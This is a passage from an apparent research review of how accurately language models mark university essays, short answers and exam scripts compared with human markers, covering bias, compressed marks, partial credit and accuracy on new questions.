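A second language model is a much weaker check on the first than a second human opinion. The three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. If two models both give a First-class essay 63, they may agree only because both compress marks into a narrow range.

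### Why stretching the marks raised QWK and the average error

Because the errors were systematic, arithmetic might correct them. Corsi and colleagues worked out two corrections on the calibration set and then applied them to the test set.

The simpler correction adds the same number of marks to every assignment. Claude marked too low on average. Adding 3.9 marks raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and lowered its mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71. GPT's error also fell, by about 0.4 marks. Gemini's marks were already close to the right level and did not reliably improve.

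The other correction also stretches the marks to match the spread of the human marks. For Claude, this raised QWK further, to 0.491, but the mean absolute error rose to 7.58, which is worse than with no correction.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that the machine marks average 61 and the correction doubles every mark's distance from 61. A strong essay that deserves 75 and got 64 now gets 67, which is closer. But two ordinary essays that both deserve 62 and got 64 and 58 now get 67 and 55, so their errors grow from 2 and 4 marks to 5 and 7. Most essays are ordinary, so the average error rises. QWK can rise at the same time because it also depends on whether the marks have the right spread.

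The stretch that gives the smallest squared error is the correlation with the human marks divided by the ratio of the machine marks' spread to the human spread. Rough calculations from the published figures give

- Cambridge: 0.68 ÷ 0.47 = 1.4
- Manchester Metropolitan: 0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75
- Nottingham: 0.48 ÷ 0.70 = 0.69

Stretching the marks moderately would therefore have made them more accurate at Cambridge. At the other two universities, the most accurate adjustment would have narrowed the marks even further, because they tracked the quality of the essays too weakly to justify even their modest spread. The larger problem at both of these universities was that the models ranked the essays poorly, and rescaling the marks does not change the ranking.

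### Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge

The combined models' mean absolute error was 3.1 marks higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. One possible reason is the mix of grades. The models were most accurate on work in the 60s, and Manchester Metropolitan had less of it. To see how much this mattered, Corsi and colleagues used a standard method, the Kitagawa decomposition, which splits a difference between two averages into two parts. For each degree class,

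effect of the grade mix = difference in shares × average of the two errors

effect of accuracy = average of the two shares × difference in errors

On work marked in the 60s, the models were wrong by an average of 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. That class made up 36% of the work at Manchester Metropolitan and 53% at Cambridge. The effect of the mix is the difference in shares times the average error, (0.36 − 0.53) × 3.9 = −0.7 marks. The effect of accuracy is the average share times the difference in errors, 0.445 × 3.0 = 1.3 marks. Across all classes, the mix of grades accounts for 0.4 marks of the gap in average error between the universities, or about an eighth. The other 2.7 marks come from the models being less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan on work of the same class.

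The models' average error was the same for Nottingham as for Cambridge, even though they marked Nottingham essays less accurately than Cambridge essays of the same class. The lower accuracy added 0.8 marks to Nottingham's average error, but a favourable mix of grades reduced it by 0.7 marks.

The study's data do not show why Manchester Metropolitan's work was harder to mark. The type of assignment does not seem to explain it, since the size of the errors there, ignoring direction, did not differ reliably between essays, reports, case studies and reflective pieces. On average, though, the models marked research reports 6.0 marks too low and coursework essays only 1.4 too low. The students' writing may have differed, or the lecturers may have rewarded different things. Less consistent human marking would also produce larger errors in every class, and this cannot be ruled out because each assignment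 had only one human mark.

The published margins of error for this comparison are probably too narrow, because they treat all 608 test assignments as independent. Several assignments often came from the same student, and a student's essays tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Even so, a difference this large should discourage a university from relying on another university's results.

### Lenient or harsh?

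The three models in Corsi and colleagues' study gave lower marks than the human markers, by 1.5 to 3.6 marks on average. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, which Times Higher Education covered in *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). They had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, chosen from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. ChatGPT marked seven criteria, which the researchers combined using the course's own weights. The human marks averaged 66.1.

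| What ChatGPT received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric, with essays kept in separate conversations | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Rubric, with all essays in one conversation | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Rubric and human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Rubric, human marks and markers' feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The figures are average differences from the human marks. The first, +1.2, could be due to chance, but all the others are statistically significant.

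Press accounts made the errors sound larger than they were. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports average differences of up to 16.1 marks and differences of up to 40 marks on an individual essay. The first figure is for content alone and the second is for organisation alone. Overall marks differed by up to 7.3 on average and by up to 24 on an individual essay.

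Kay and colleagues also found that ChatGPT severely compressed the range of marks. According to their statistical model, it would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80.

Compression helps to explain why studies disagree about leniency. A scorer that compresses marks has a crossing point, where its marks match the human ones on average. It is generous to work below that point and harsh to work above it. In Corsi and colleagues' results the crossing point was about 60, and a straight line through the combined models' marks gives

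average error = 0.73 × (60 − average human mark)

The same scorer, with the same instructions, would give a class that averages 50 about 7 marks too many and a class that averages 70 about 7 too few. A researcher who tested only one of these classes would report that the scorer was lenient or harsh, which would be wrong for the other class.

Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues (2025), in *Grading the Graders*, avoided this problem by looking at weak and strong work separately. Their study also used undergraduate psychology essays. According to Corsi and colleagues' summary, the machine gave weaker essays higher marks than the instructors did, and stronger essays lower marks.

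The mix of students is only part of the explanation, because the crossing point also moves. The formula predicts that Kay's essays, which averaged 66, would get about 4 marks too few, but ChatGPT usually gave them too many. Both the model and the way people use it matter. GPT-5.1 gave 3.6 marks too few when it marked essays in separate conversations and 7.3 too many when it marked them all in one, a difference of almost 11 marks with the same rubric and essays. Kay and colleagues suspect that the model adjusts its standard as the conversation goes on, but they did not check whether later essays got higher marks. Until someone does, a lecturer who uses ChatGPT would be wise to start a new conversation for every essay.

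Different crossing points could also explain two results that Kay and colleagues describe as conflicting. Usher and Faraon (2025) found that a language model marked weak student projects too high but came closer to the human marks on stronger ones. Yavuz, Çelik and Yavaş Çelik (2025) found the closest agreement on weak essays by learners of English. A high crossing point would produce the first result, and a low one would produce the second.

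### Better results from school essays in Estonia

Language models have done much better on school essays in Estonian. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested OpenAI and Google models on 1,545 essays from trial national examinations in Estonia, about half by year 9 pupils and half by year 12 pupils. As in Corsi and colleagues' study, the models received the rubric and one essay at a time, with no marked examples. Their scores were about as close to the human assessors' scores as those were to each other, and tended to fall within the assessors' range. The result is more impressive because Estonian has only about 900,000 native speakers, so the models had far less text to learn from than in English.

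Neither study gave the models any examples, so the difference is probably due mainly to the task. The school essays are nominally 200 words long in year 9 and 400 in year 12, and topics such as career choices or healthy eating require no specialist knowledge. The rubric has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. Vocabulary, grammar, spelling, punctuation and formatting account for 15 of the 27 points, and some of those depend on counting mistakes. The official score gives more weight to content, but Karjus and colleagues report unweighted scores. A psychology essay has no comparable group of marks on which a model can match human markers by counting errors.

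The range of work was also wider. In a trial examination, some pupils wrote only a title or a few words, or handed in a poem, and received zero. The researchers kept these essays in the data, which probably raised the agreement figures, because any competent scorer can tell them apart from serious attempts. University students seldom submit such work for a degree.

Matching the human assessors may not be a very demanding standard here, because when two assessors differ widely, a machine can easily produce a score between theirs. In the real year-12 examination, a third person reads the essay when two assessors differ by more than 30%. This happened with 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Of the 96 pupils who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher score.

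The Estonian result is good evidence that a language model can mark short, general essays against a detailed rubric about as well as trained assessors do. It is much weaker evidence that a model could do the same for a 2,000-word essay on memory research, where most of the marks depend on knowledge and argument.

Li, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found that agreement between language models and human markers depended heavily on the setting. Corsi and colleagues interpret this review and another as showing that the best results came mostly from standardised public collections of essays, and that results were markedly worse on smaller sets of real classroom work. Some of this advantage may be artificial, because public collections often include the human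 marks, and a language model may have been trained on both the essays and the marks.

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), a study of university essays, is among the least favourable. Corsi and colleagues cite it as a case in which agreement with instructors' marks was not statistically significant. This result should worry anyone who plans to use a model on similar essays, but it does not prove that there was no agreement. With 40 essays, for instance, a correlation of 0.30 would narrowly fail the usual test of significance.

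### What marked examples might change

Corsi and colleagues deliberately gave the models no marked examples, because they wanted to test them as most staff currently use them and to measure how well they judge essays without learning from local marks. They also point to the practical difficulty of choosing examples. In earlier research on other tasks, changing the order of the same examples could move a model from nearly its best accuracy to little better than guessing. A lecturer with a few dozen marked essays could not reliably find the best selection.

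These are good reasons for the design, but the results do not show how well the same models would mark with local examples. Unlike a general rubric, an example can show a model what this department calls a First. On short essays by learners of English, Yancey and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 came close to human agreement only when the instructions included marked examples. Even then, it did worse than a conventional trained scoring system.

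The closest test on university essays is less encouraging. When Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT human marks, with or without feedback, its average marks were closer to the human ones, and its marks slightly less compressed, than when it marked all the essays in one conversation with only the rubric. But compression was weakest when each essay had a separate conversation, even though ChatGPT then had no human marks to learn from. Kay and colleagues seem not to have tried starting a new conversation for each essay and including the same few marked examples every time, which is what a lecturer would most naturally do. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, which were no longer OpenAI's current models when they submitted the paper. Queen Mary's system still compressed its marks somewhat, although its recommended instructions contain six to nine marked examples.

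Instead of showing marked essays to the model, a lecturer can use them to calculate a fixed adjustment to all of its marks, as Corsi and colleagues did with Claude. This needs fewer marked essays than training a scorer, but still more than a handful. Claude's errors varied from one assignment to another with a standard deviation of about 9 marks, so an adjustment based on 40 essays would have a margin of error of about 9 ÷ √40 × 1.96, or roughly 3 marks. That is accurate enough to correct a model that is 7 marks too generous, but it could easily increase the error of a model that is only 1 or 2 marks out.

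## Language models marking short answers and exam questions

In the best recent studies, language models have matched human markers much more closely on short answers and structured exam questions than on university essays. A lecturer who sets a short question usually has a list of what a good answer should contain and can give it to the model, whereas the models in Corsi and colleagues' study had no such list for psychology essays. Most of the remaining difficulty is with answers that are partly right.

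### How a partly right answer gets its mark

Suppose an exam asks why a man with anaemia, who has too few red blood cells, feels weak and struggles to exercise. An invented marking scheme gives one mark for each of four points:

- his blood carries less oxygen
- less oxygen reaches his muscle cells
- respiration in those cells slows down
- the cells therefore release less energy

A student writes, "He has fewer red blood cells, so his muscles don't get enough oxygen and he runs out of energy." The lecturer gives two marks. The student states the second point and clearly implies the first, but leaves out respiration. The lecturer reads "runs out of energy" as an everyday way of saying the man is tired, which was already given in the question.

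A model that marks against a reference answer compares the student's answer with a full-mark answer and gives a single overall mark. This student's answer closely resembles the reference, so the model could easily give it three marks. A model that marks against a list of points decides on each one separately, so the lecturer can see which decision was wrong. A correct total does not guarantee correct decisions, because a model that credited the energy point but missed the first one would also give two marks.

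### Ten yes-or-no decisions on each answer

Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, counted wrong decisions of this kind on two biology questions, one about anaemia and the other about how carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke makes exercise harder. High-school pupils wrote the answers in Hebrew. Both questions had the same ten yes-or-no criteria. The training set held answers from 669 pupils, and the test set held those of another 152, collected two years later. The expert who had designed the questions and a second expert each marked the test answers.

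The researchers fine-tuned a Hebrew version of BERT on the training set. They gave three general-purpose models only a few marked examples for each criterion. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) received between two and ten, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (both late 2025) received ten. The table shows the average number of criteria, out of ten, that each scorer judged differently from the first expert. It gives separate averages for answers in which that expert had found none, five or all ten of the points.

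| | Smoking: 0 points | 5 points | 10 points | Anaemia: 0 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten examples | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 5.57 | 4.00 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 1.10 | 2.70 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.33 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 2.22 | 0 |
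| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.80 | 3.50 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 3.33 | 0 |

Nearly all the automatic markers were accurate on completely wrong or completely right answers, and less accurate on partly right ones. The second expert was about equally accurate throughout. When given two examples, GPT-4o misjudged an average of three or more criteria per answer on answers that contained four to six of the points. With ten examples, it misjudged between 2.2 and 2.8. These figures are rough because there were only about 14 answers at each score level.

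Claude was the exception on the anaemia question, where it found more than five points on average in answers that contained none. The instructions came from earlier work with GPT-4o and may not have suited Claude, but with very similar instructions it did better than either GPT model on the smoking question. The study does not explain the difference.

Middling answers produce more marking errors than the errors on the best and worst answers would predict. On the smoking question, GPT-4o with ten examples wrongly credited an average of 0.60 of the ten points missing from each of the worst answers, and overlooked an average of 0.18 of the ten points in each of the best. If it judged each point equally well in every answer, an answer with five points present and five missing would produce an average of 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 errors. The actual figure was 2.4, about six times as many, probably because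 pupils who partly understand a topic write more sentences that only partly make a point.

The human standard in this study was unusually high. The second expert had marked some of the training answers with the same rubric, and went over the rubric again with the first expert before marking the test answers. The Open University markers in Haley and colleagues' study were much less consistent, and a machine might compare better with them.

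### A few examples or several hundred

The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the GPT models on partly right answers, but it needed far more human marking. It was trained on 13,380 yes-or-no decisions (669 pupils, two questions and ten criteria), whereas ten examples per criterion for each question would total 200. The GPT models did slightly better on completely right answers.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons that also favoured fine-tuning. In the first, Ferreira Mello and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with a few examples on undergraduate computer science answers in English and school biology answers in Brazilian Portuguese, and fine-tuned BERT models did better on both. In the second, *Performance of the pre-trained large language model GPT-4* (Kortemeyer, 2024) found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, did worse than fine-tuned BERT-type models on collections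 of science answers.

These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. However, GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o with the same ten examples, so a newer model does not necessarily mark better. Few-shot marking can also be expensive. Running GPT-5.2 and Claude on the 304 test answers cost about $1,000, or roughly $1.60 per answer for each model, because each answer required 30 judgements (ten criteria, three times each).

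### Medical and Finnish university courses

In *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, Grévisse (2024) had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, both from 2023, mark 2,288 answers to 82 questions at the University of Luxembourg. The models received the lecturer's rubric or sample answer. For both models, the median difference from the lecturer's mark was 17% of the marks available.

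Grévisse concludes that the models agreed with lecturers best on completely right and completely wrong answers. The figures support this better for right answers than for wrong ones. When GPT-4 gave full marks, the lecturer had also done so in 91% of cases, compared with 72% for Gemini. But both models typically gave a third of the marks to answers that the lecturer had marked zero.

Some of Gemini's errors came from the marking key. When a question asked for three items and the key listed more, Gemini sometimes required every item in the key. One student's answer contained only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and Gemini's mark for it varied between zero and full marks in repeated runs.

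Newer models did much better in a study at Sorbonne University in Paris. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) used 902 medical students' answers to 12 questions, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1. Three human markers agreed at a QWK of 0.90 to 0.92. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, tested in September 2025, agreed with the markers' majority score at 0.88 to 0.90. GPT-5 reached 0.77 to 0.79, and the older GPT-4o about 0.3.

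Claude was still probably a little less accurate than one human marker. The combined mark of three people is steadier than one person's, so a perfect scorer would agree with it at about 0.98, not 0.91. Four of the five questions on which people agreed least were also among the hardest for both Claude and the next-best model. Sidali and colleagues suspect that these questions or their marking guidelines were not precise enough.

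GPT-4o also did badly on 557 answers from 215 postgraduate students on a course about mechanical ventilation, where its marks agreed only weakly with those of human markers (Jade and Yartsev, 2025). Another possible cause of the Paris result is that Sidali and colleagues gave the models many answers to the same question at once. In early trials for *Automatic Short Answer Grading for Finnish with ChatGPT*, Chang and Ginter (2024) noticed that marking became visibly worse when they included more than one answer.

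In their main experiment, Chang and Ginter tested the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,000 answers to 100 questions from ten undergraduate courses at the University of Turku. They had no rubrics or reference answers to give the models. GPT-4 reached a QWK of 0.6 on 19 questions without examples and on 44 with one example of each possible mark. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 8 and 21. With only 20 test answers per question, chance affects which questions pass this threshold, but the overall improvement from adding examples is clear.

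In one case, GPT-3.5 failed a student for placing the surgeon Ambroise Paré in the 17th century instead of the 16th, although the lecturer had passed the answer. The lecturer had also passed another answer that placed Paré in the 18th century. When the instructions included this second answer as an example of a pass, GPT-3.5 passed the student.

### Why short answers go wrong in the middle and essays at the ends

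Corsi and colleagues found the largest errors on very good and very bad essays, the reverse of the pattern in the biology answers. Much of the difference comes from what the marks mean. A short answer gets zero if it contains none of the points and full marks if it contains all of them, so a model that recognises either case can assign the right mark. The hard decisions are about half-expressed points, which are mostly in answers that earn middling marks.

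An essay mark of 75 is not based on such a list. When a model cannot distinguish an essay worth 75 from one worth 68, it tends to give a mark close to the typical one, which causes small errors for average essays but large errors for very strong or very weak ones.

The two studies also measured different things. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues counted wrong decisions, whereas Corsi and colleagues compared final marks. If a model misses two points in a half-right answer and wrongly credits two others, it has made four errors but the total is correct. In an answer that deserves zero, every error adds undeserved credit, so errors can't cancel out. If the biology study had compared totals, its results for partly correct answers would probably have looked better.

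Short-answer marks can also bunch towards the middle. GPT-4 and Gemini, for example, gave worthless medical answers a third of the marks. In Turku, lecturers failed 59 of 200 answers marked only as pass or fail, while GPT-3.5 failed only 18 without examples and 53 with them.

### A mathematics exam under two marking policies

Longer exam questions need more decisions about partial credit, because a wrong final result may follow from mostly correct reasoning. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six configurations of 2026 models on an undergraduate exam in discrete mathematics. The exam had seven questions, on topics such as proof, probability and shortest paths, and 28 students took part. A strict grading policy required explicit evidence and complete justification, while a liberal one gave credit for valid ideas even if the notation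 or wording was imperfect. The table shows results for the exam totals.

| | Mean absolute error, strict | Liberal | Correlation with human totals, strict | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 14.7 | 11.8 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
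| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The liberal policy reduced every model's error but mostly did not improve how well the models ranked the students. It seems to have worked mainly by raising marks that were too low. Sapkota and Murshed added it after seeing that the strict policy was too harsh on this exam, so some improvement was to be expected. The fall in Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation could be due to chance, since with 28 students the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78.

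Even the smallest of these errors is large, because the human totals spanned only about 30 marks. If those totals followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, giving every student the average total would have produced an error of about 6 marks, less than any of the models. Harshness also accumulates over an exam. Under the strict policy, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was wrong by an average of 2.3 marks per question, or 16.0 over the seven questions. Its average error on the total was also 16.0, so almost none of its errors cancelled out.

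The way the researchers ran the test may have contributed to the poor results. They used the companies' ordinary chat services and gave the models files containing many students' answers, which they had to split into three for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Studies that gave models of similar age one student's work at a time got much better results.

### What "never give partial credit" did to computing marks

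In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, a study from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a practical computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked independently. The answers were program code, so the results may not apply to written explanations. The best configuration, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 out of 35, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61. Comparison with an average favours the model, but Gemini also did better than a single human marker in a fairer test.

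The researchers then told the models to be harsh, to award the lowest defensible score, and never to give partial credit if the code did not run correctly. Of 17 models with freely downloadable weights, 14 now had an average error of at least 8 marks, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The ban on partial credit alone was enough to make two of three models do this. The ban contradicted the rubric, which divided each question into parts with their own marks. In some cases, a model listed credit for several parts in its written comments but gave a score of 0.

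OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other leading commercial models became harsher but continued to mark, and GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.4 to 4.4. On a second exam, in machine learning with 1,038 students, the harsh instructions reduced the average error of seven of the 17 downloadable models. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, and the harsh instructions happened to offset this. As with the liberal policy in mathematics, a lower average error did not mean that the models judged individual answers better.

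Fine-tuning made the models much less sensitive to the wording of their instructions. After training on about 3,900 marked examples from the two exams, five small downloadable models agreed with the human markers at least as well as another human marker would. The harsh instructions then changed their error by no more than 0.32 marks. Few departments have that many double-marked answers, so most would do better to avoid instructions that conflict with the rubric.

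### The same physics exam in 2024, 2025 and 2026

*Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?* (Kortemeyer, 2023) found that GPT's marks correlated strongly with human marks but were not reliable enough for exams. GPT, not students, had written the solutions. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compared three generations of marking system on handwritten work from 252 students who took a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. The table gives R², the square of the correlation with the teaching assistants' marks.

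| | 2024 study | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A derivation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| A diagram | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| A numerical calculation | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Whole exam | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.94 |

The first two systems used versions of GPT-4 and marked typed transcriptions in which a written description replaced each diagram. If the description left out a curve, the model could not give credit for it. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received each student's scanned script, the worked solutions and 95 yes-or-no criteria. The model, the rubric and the handling of the scripts all changed, so the study cannot separate their effects.

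The 2026 totals were also not compressed. For each extra mark from the teaching assistants, the machine total rose by 0.997 marks on average, compared with only about 0.25 to 0.3 for Corsi and colleagues' essay models. The long list of criteria probably explains much of this, because a strong student meets more of them and the model does not assign an overall mark. Totals also look better than individual decisions because some errors cancel. On the three separate questions in the table, the machine mark rose by only 0.77 to 0.89 for each extra human mark.

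Kortemeyer thinks some of the remaining differences may be ordinary disagreements about partial credit, but nobody re-marked the disputed answers to check. In a physics Olympiad selection, *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found that AI gave partial credit for incomplete or merely plausible-looking work more readily than the examiners did. The mathematics models under the strict policy gave too little partial credit. A university therefore has to test a model on its own exam to find out whether it marks too generously or too harshly.

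### Marking 996 answers three times

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, tested how much marks change between runs by having three models mark 996 science answers three times each. The answers came from an older public collection of schoolwork. The paper identifies the models only as GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen. Each model scored five qualities from 0 to 4, such as whether the answer contained the right concepts and connected them correctly, and the mark was the average of the five scores.

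The ranking of the answers hardly changed between runs, but the exact marks often did. GPT gave the same mark in two runs 36% of the time, Qianwen 41% and DeepSeek 72%. The changes were usually small. GPT's changes averaged 0.24 marks on the four-point scale, or about one point on one of the five qualities.

Small changes can still matter near a pass mark. The three models gave correct answers an average score of 3.08 and partly correct ones 2.48, so the average correct answer is only just above a cut-off of 3. With that cut-off, GPT agreed with the official verdict of correct or incorrect on 84.5% of answers. Marking every answer incorrect would have matched the official verdict on 75%, because only about a quarter of the answers were officially correct.

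As with essays, the models shared many of their errors. All three were wrong on the same 89 answers, whereas if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about four. The official verdicts may themselves be wrong on some of the 89. The three models agreed on 841 of the 996 answers, and their shared verdict was wrong about one time in ten.

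## What happens when the questions, students or software change

A test on marked answers shows how accurate a scorer is on similar answers. Once a university uses the scorer, the answers, questions, rubric and software can all change, and any of these changes can make the scorer less accurate.

| What changes | What the scorer relied on | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same question | Students make their points in familiar ways | A student explains osmosis by describing a raisin in water |
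| The question, within a subject | Particular words and statements earn marks | "Osmosis" earned a mark last year but now appears in the question |
| The subject | Good answers share a vocabulary and a kind of reasoning | A scorer trained on biology answers marks contract law |
| The cohort | Students have similar abilities and have had similar teaching | A new lecturer illustrates osmosis with sugar instead of salt |
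| The marking standard | The same work earns the same mark | The department starts to reward the use of evidence |
| The model version | The same instructions and answer produce much the same mark | A company updates the model behind a marking tool |
| How students write | Clear writing usually comes with understanding | Weak students ask a chatbot to rewrite their drafts |

A new academic year often brings several of these changes at once, so a university that sees accuracy fall may not be able to tell which one caused it.

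### New answers, new questions and new subjects

*SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a research competition that tested systems separately on new answers, new questions and new subjects. It used two collections of short science answers. Beetle has 56 questions about basic electricity, which students answered in conversation with a tutoring program, and SciEntsBank has 197 questions from 15 science subjects. The organisers held back some of the answers to the training questions for the "unseen answers" test, every answer to certain questions for "unseen questions", and three whole SciEntsBank subjects for "unseen domains".

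The scorers had a reference answer to each question. In one version of the task, they labelled each student answer as correct, contradictory or incorrect, and partly correct answers counted as incorrect. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. It also includes the best results from *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, in which Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned much newer language models on the same collections.

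| Macro-F1 | Beetle, unseen answers | Beetle, unseen questions | SciEntsBank, unseen answers | SciEntsBank, unseen questions | SciEntsBank, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, 2013 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| CoMeT, 2013 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| SoftCardinality, 2013 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Simple word overlap, 2013 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
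| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | not given | 0.71 | not given | 0.76 | 0.74 |

ETS and CoMeT did best on familiar questions, but on new SciEntsBank questions they did no better than a simple word-overlap program. SoftCardinality was mediocre on familiar questions but among the best on new ones. A university that chose a scorer by its accuracy on familiar questions could therefore pick a poor one for a course that sets new questions every year.

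Automatic scorers did only slightly worse on questions from a new subject than on new questions from a subject they had been trained on. Without marked answers to a question, a scorer has to compare the student's answer with the reference answer, and it can probably do this about equally well in most science subjects.

Sun and colleagues' scorer takes the question, the student's answer and a written description of each possible mark, and picks the description that best fits the answer. It can mark a new question once someone supplies the descriptions. Its results are not strictly comparable with those from 2013, because Sun and colleagues gave partly correct answers their own label and counted contradictory ones as incorrect. Each figure is also the best score from 16 versions tested on the same answers, which makes it slightly too high. Even so, the improvement on new SciEntsBank questions,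 from 0.47 to 0.76, is probably too large for these differences to explain.

More recent models still lose accuracy on new questions. In *I understand why I got this grade* (2024), a fine-tuned Mistral model correctly labelled 75% of new answers to familiar questions, but only 59% of answers to new questions. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 43% and 41% respectively, so the model's advantage fell from 32 percentage points to 18. *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a scorer that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SciEntsBank, although the scorer's improvement over earlier ones was largest on new questions.

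A scorer's performance can drop even more when it is used on a different collection of answers. Sun and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on several English collections and tested it on three others. On iStudio, an English collection, its macro-F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the same model trained on iStudio answers. The figures were 0.57 and 0.70 on a German collection, and 0.48 and 0.70 on a Portuguese one.

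Part of any such gap may come from the human marks. In *Determinants of grader agreement*, Padó and Padó (2021) compared six other collections, counting two markers as agreeing if their marks differed by less than half the marks available. Markers agreed on 96% of answers to questions from the US citizenship test, but on 77% of answers from a German university programming course. A scorer that moved from the citizenship questions to the programming course would appear to get worse even if it marked both equally well. SciEntsBank and Beetle have only one human mark per answer, so nobody can calculate how closely a second marker would have agreed.

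### Language models on 14 collections of student work

A prompted language model has no training questions, but its accuracy still varies greatly between sets of questions. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) brings together six collections of essays and eight of short answers on one website. Researchers download the answers, mark them with their own scorer and upload the results, which the site compares with hidden human marks.

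Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested the site with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, models from 2024 and 2025. They used six kinds of instructions, which gave the model five marked examples, gave it general marking principles, told it to look for the best explanation of what the student had written, or combined two of these approaches. The models' average QWK was 0.42 to 0.43 on essays and 0.34 to 0.43 on the six short-answer collections with numerical marks.

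The results behind these averages vary widely. GPT-4o mini reached a QWK of 0.96 on the ASAP essays from the 2012 contest, but only 0.10 with one set of instructions on ASAP++, which adds new marks to essays from the same contest. The most likely reason is the mark scale. ASAP mixes eight questions, some marked out of 3 and one out of 60. The QWK of 0.96 seems to cover all eight together. If so, a scorer would get a high value just by giving about 2 to essays marked out of 3 and about 40 to essays marked out of 60. The averages also include an operating systems course with only three to eight test answers per question.

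The instructions that worked best for one course could work worst for another. On chemistry answers, Gemini reached a QWK of 0.70 with five marked examples and 0.51 with only general principles. On a collection of engineering answers, it scored −0.20 with the examples, which is worse than chance, and 0.26 with the principles.

Seuti and Ray Choudhury also took the five examples from a different collection. When examples from another set of school essays replaced the ASAP ones, QWK fell by 5% for GPT-4o mini, rose by 9% for Gemini and fell by 96% for Llama, possibly because Llama copied the mark scale of the examples. When the models marked short English writing tasks using examples from school science answers, QWK fell by between 9% and 17% for all three. Each of these results comes from a single random choice of examples, so the exact percentages mean little, but a lecturer should not assume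 that last year's examples will suit a different kind of question.

### Essays on a new question

An essay scorer trained on other topics may lack the knowledge to judge the arguments in answers to a new question. Li and Ng give the example of an essay on whether to support Obamacare, the American health insurance reform. Deciding whether its evidence is persuasive takes some knowledge of the policy.

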